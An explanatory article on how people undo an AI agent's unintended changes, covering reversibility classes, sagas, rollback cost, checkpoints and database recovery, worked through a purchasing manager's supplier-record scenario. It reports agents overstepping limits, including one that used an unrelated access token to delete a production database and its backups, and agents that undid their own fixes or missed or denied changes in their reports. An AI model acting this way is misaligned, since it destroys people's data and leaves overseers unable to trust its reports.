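Suppose the purchasing manager doesn't open the manifest until the afternoon of 4 March. By then the payment run has sent $2,300 to the wrong account, and the forwarding rule has copied six suppliers' replies to an outside mailbox. That morning she changed the payment terms in record 0287 to 45 days, without noticing the wrong account number beside them. She can still restore the old bank details, but this won't return the money. Restoring the whole record would also erase her change to the payment terms.

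### Exact reversal, compensation and permanent effects

A change is exactly reversible if someone can return everything it affected to its earlier state. It is compensable if exact reversal is impossible but a further action, such as a refund, leads to an acceptable result. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four similar types, while *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes numbered R0 to R4.

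| Effect | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example from the supplier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Idempotent | R0 | Reading 412 records |
| Exactly reversible | Reversible | R1 | Wrong bank details before anyone uses them |
| Compensable | Compensable | R2 | $49 add-on |
| Recovery needs another person or open-ended effort | No separate type | R3 | Add-on's access to contacts |
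| Irreversible | Irreversible | R4 | Suppliers' replies in an outside mailbox |

The two papers disagree about sent emails. Zhai and colleagues call them compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored message. Both classifications are reasonable, because a correction can stop the wrong firm from acting on another supplier's terms, but the firm will still know them. The manifest entry should include both facts.

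Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A full copy of the earlier state exists, either in an accessible history or in a backup made beforehand.
- The person or agent responsible can already write it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The wrong account number in record 0287 met all three conditions until 23:00 on 3 March. The database kept the old number, the manager could type it back in, and no payment had used the new one. Then an outside firm received $2,300, so she could no longer undo everything by correcting the record.

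A tool's name is a poor guide to its class. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of the three. An agent that closes a tab containing someone's notes could therefore do no harm or lose them all, depending on the browser and the editor.

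People also disagree about which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools, of which 203 can change something. It labels 57% of those 203 as irreversible, but the labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with help from an AI, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were stricter. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests deciding the class before an action runs and requiring explicit authorisation if nobody can compensate for it. This rule is sensible, but it depends on labels that reviewers can agree on.

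### Sagas

In 1987, the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described a way to organise compensation, called a saga. A saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If the first k steps succeed and the next one fails, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Here Tᵢ is a step and Cᵢ is the action that compensates for it. The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent adds a supplier to the database, orders $600 of paper from it and then fails to book a delivery. The saga cancels the order before removing the supplier, because removing the supplier first would leave an order with no supplier.

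Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can act on it before the compensation runs. The paper supplier may have already cut the paper to size. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that compensation need not reverse every outside consequence.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to agents. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the workflow. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified offered any rollback mechanism.

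A saga would not suit the purchasing manager, because it would reverse all 62 changes and she wants to keep 54 of them.

### How far back to go

Zhai and colleagues study a related problem, in which a user changes a request while the agent is still working. They measure the cost of going back to an earlier step as

cost = C_comp + C_waste

C_comp is the cost of the compensating actions, and C_waste is the cost of the work the agent throws away. The paper's rule is to find the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact reversal, then undo that action and everything after it. If step 8 of 12 is a booking for the wrong date, the agent keeps steps 1 to 7 and undoes steps 8 to 12. The paper proves that this rollback point has the lowest cost if both costs rise as the agent goes further back. Undoing only the steps after it would leave the wrong booking in place.

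In 1,008 runs of simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, this rule matched the quality of starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. It works less well once a task is over. If the email to the wrong firm was the fifth of the 19, the agent would also compensate for the 14 correct emails that followed, sending those suppliers corrections they didn't need. With a manifest, the manager can reverse only the wrong entries.

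Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio, ρ, which is the share of a task's available tools whose actions change nothing or are exactly reversible. They conclude that in a run of n actions, at least (1 − ρ)n can be expected to have costs that no algorithm can avoid, but this is true only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. Suppose the supplier agent has eight tools, and only those for sending email and buying things lack an exact reversal, so ρ is 0.75. At least a quarter of its actions should then have unavoidable costs. But if it makes 412 reads and 59 calls that change something, only the 19 emails and the purchase have them, or about 4% of its actions. The ratio is reasonable for comparing sets of tools, but it doesn't predict the result of a particular run well.

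### Protecting later edits

Restoring an item's earlier state can be a mistake if someone has worked on it since. Waghmare and Sufi changed a text file as an agent would, sometimes added a later edit, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. One was a three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version. The results were the same for all four test files.

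| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

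Their other tests gave similar results. Deleting a table that an agent's tool had created returned the database to exactly its original state, but also erased a row someone had added in the meantime. In Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest commit (a saved set of changes) instead removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

For a database record, the safest method is a conditional update, such as "set the account to 4471 if it is now 9020". In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this restored the old value if nobody else had edited the row, and otherwise changed nothing. It also preserved edits to other rows. The tests' edits were made one after another, so they don't cover someone saving a record during a restore.

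### The procedure

1. Stop anything that is still making changes, including standing rules, scheduled jobs and the agent itself.
2. Choose which entries to reverse, and look for other entries that depend on them.
3. Compare each item's current value with the value the agent left. If they differ, someone has edited the item since.
4. Reverse the chosen changes, starting with those that nothing else depends on.
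5. Compensate for effects that have no exact reversal.
6. Read each system again to confirm the result.
7. Record the undo as a new set of entries.

The manager first has to prevent further effects, because the forwarding rule copies every new reply and the next payment run is at 23:00. She notes the rule's conditions and destination, then deletes it. She also withdraws the add-on's access to her contacts and asks the finance department to hold payments to the three suppliers.

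The database rule that altered the bank details is easier to overlook. If the manager corrected record 0287 while the rule was on, the rule would copy the account ending 4471 to the sister companies' records, 0113, 0288 and 0290. Correcting 0288 would then copy the account ending 1836 to the other three, and correcting 0290 would copy the one ending 6052. All four records would end up with that last account, including 0113, which had been correct. An administrator therefore has to suspend the rule before the corrections begin, and fix it before turning it back on.

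She decides to reverse all eight unexpected changes. The three account numbers still end in 9020, matching the manifest, so nobody has edited them since. She restores only the account number in record 0287 because the payment terms there have changed. If a colleague has added notes to the exported supplier list, she should save them somewhere private before deleting the file.

The add-on's access to contacts depends on the purchase, so she confirms that the access has ended before requesting the refund. Otherwise she might lose the add-on's settings page while its maker could still read her contacts.

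To compensate for the payment, the firm asks for its $2,300 back and pays supplier 0287, which is still waiting for its money. Until the refund arrives, the firm will have paid $4,600 for one $2,300 invoice. The manager also sends a correction to the firm that got the wrong email and tells the six suppliers about the forwarded replies.

Permission for the original task doesn't cover undoing mistakes made during it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, treats compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation.

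| Unexpected change | Action taken | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Account in record 0287 | Restored 4471 and kept the 45-day terms | $2,300 to recover |
| Account in record 0288 | Restored 1836 | Nothing |
| Account in record 0290 | Restored 6052 | Nothing |
| Mail-forwarding rule | Deleted the rule | Six replies in an outside mailbox |
| Exported supplier list | Deleted the file | Any downloaded copies |
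| Email to the wrong firm | Sent a correction | The firm has seen the terms |
| Add-on's access to contacts | Withdrew the access | Any contacts already copied |
| Add-on bought for $49 | Requested a refund | $49 until the refund arrives |

Only the corrections to records 0288 and 0290 leave no remaining side effects. The correction to record 0287 would also have left none if the manager had acted before 23:00 the previous evening.

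The new entries should include the last column, along with the time of each action and the person who took it. Someone who finds two payments of $2,300 in April can then see that one was a mistake. The suspended database rule needs an entry too, or people may forget that it is off.

### Asking an agent to make the repair

The manager could hand the repair back to an agent, but agents are not yet good at it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 situations in which an agent had made a mistake during a simulated task. They restored each situation and had up to 12 models continue from it with different amounts of help. A repair plan helped most. It described what the mistaken action had changed, a tested way to reverse it if one existed, and when to involve the user.

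For a complete recovery, an agent had to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. If the task had a user who could reply, the agent also had to tell that user about the error.

| Help given | Errors corrected, all models | Complete recoveries, all models | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 15% |
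| Location of the mistake | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 27% |

The rates are low partly because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and another 57 had no known fix. GPT-6.1 Sol performed best, though it ran in only two of the three test environments. Where a fix was known there, it completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. Newer models may do better.

A repair plan contains much the same information as a good manifest entry. Telling an agent that something went wrong made almost no difference, so the results support recording the steps for undoing a change.

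Finishing the task is weak evidence that the agent has repaired the damage. In one environment, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In another environment, agents with a repair plan corrected the error at some point in 84 runs, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. The manager should therefore check the result after the agent has stopped, even if an earlier check looked fine.

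### Checkpoints and their limits

A checkpoint is a saved state that software can return to. Restoring one can seem simpler than reversing individual entries because nobody has to work out what changed.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both the agent's context and its working folder each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write itself a note about what went wrong and try again from there. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the software restored the context but not the files, the rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding at all.

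AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder. It can't undo network requests or changes in outside services, so in the supplier task it could recover at most the exported list, and only if the agent had saved it in that folder.

Anthropic recommends Claude Code's rewind feature for undoing edits that introduced bugs, but it has documented gaps, including the shell commands and subagents mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's developer guide, Claude Code backs up a file before one of its own editing tools changes it, so a file changed only by a shell command usually has no backup. Restore points are also tied to the user's prompts. If the user gives only one instruction, the only restore point is the start of the task, and returning to it discards the good edits along with the bad ones.

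*Planarian* covers remote databases as well as local files. When an agent changes a database, the software saves the affected rows, makes the change and records which rows it touched, all in one transaction. To undo the changes, it works through them in reverse order, putting back old rows and deleting new ones, and then restores the local files and programs. In a test with 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the total time.

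The prototype supports only SQL databases and blocks any call it can't make reversible. A version that covered email would have to block all 19 messages, including the 18 the manager wanted. The prototype also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. But the manager edited the payment terms, so restoring the saved row would probably change them back to 30 days.

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can cause new side effects. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that restored agents may repeat payments and other external actions they had already completed. The manifest should therefore be stored outside the checkpoint, so that the agent can read a list of those actions before it continues.

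Going back also doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs. It judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them, but that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The saved state may also be bad. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent snapshot can still contain a document that failed its checks.

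### Old values and separate backups

Exactly reversing a change always requires the old data. Kaya and colleagues summarise two incidents in which an agent deleted the backups along with the original.

In February 2026, a coding agent moving DataTalks.Club's systems to new infrastructure ran a command that deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

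In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS had trouble with a login during a test task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups and later changed its software to delay deletions.

A manifest could have listed either deletion accurately, but an entry reading "production database deleted" doesn't contain the data needed to rebuild the database. As with Replit's rollback, the data survived because copies existed somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

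The full contents of the 18 deleted supplier records should therefore be stored where the agent's account can't edit or delete them, and the manifest should link to them. A copy of the whole 412-row table would take up almost no space.

### How much databases can recover

Kaya and colleagues measured how much of an agent's damage people could undo with each database's own tools. One part of the study used scripted mistakes, and the other used real agents.

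In the scripted layer, they applied 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or updating every row, to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. They varied the permissions in five ways:

- the access that each database gives by default
- restricted access based on the vendor's advice
- default access behind a weak filter for dangerous commands
- default access behind a strong filter
- restricted access combined with the strong filter

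They also compared the databases' default recovery features with the minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation. A script tried to restore the data after every mistake.

With default permissions and no added backup, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and database permanently destroyed protected rows. With the minimum backup, none did. This shows that the vendors' instructions work, but not how much a real firm would recover, because the researchers took each backup just before the mistake, so there were no legitimate changes to lose in between. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore. Someone who restores data after an agent's mistake should check the user accounts separately.

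The second layer consisted of 9,468 trials with six small open-weight models and nine database systems. The tasks contained hazards, such as an unclear request to clean up test data. The table covers the main trials, with 432 for each combination of system and permission setting.

| Database system | Lost rows before recovery | Permanent loss, default access | Permanent loss, restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
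| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 5.1% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 15.5% | No user accounts |

Agents damaged Cassandra about as often as PostgreSQL. But Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table, and those snapshots undid every loss under default access. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default. The recovery test ran within seconds, but a person who noticed the deletion more than eight minutes later would have lost the table.

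Restricted access reduced permanent loss on six of the eight systems that have user accounts. Much of that benefit came from protecting the backup copy of the orders mentioned earlier. Restrictions hardly reduced the loss of original rows on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch or ClickHouse, because the restricted accounts could still delete or change them. A firm therefore needs to keep old values even if it limits what its agents can do.

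These percentages depend heavily on the setup:

- MySQL normally keeps a log that can help rebuild data, but the researchers loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial.
- On Valkey, the production data was in the database that every connection opens first, so commands meant for test data sometimes erased it.
- Each system had only 36 versions of the tasks, and repeated trials usually ended the same way, so the true uncertainty is larger than 432 trials would suggest.
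- The researchers added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing their first results.
- They didn't test frontier models or commercial agents.

The agents' own reports were a poor basis for recovery. Of 739 main trials that caused damage, at least 20% left no usable account of what had happened. In most of these, the agent either reached the turn limit before reporting or missed or denied the change in its report, as happened in at least 4% of written reports. The researchers advise operators to compare the database before and after the task to find out what needs restoring.
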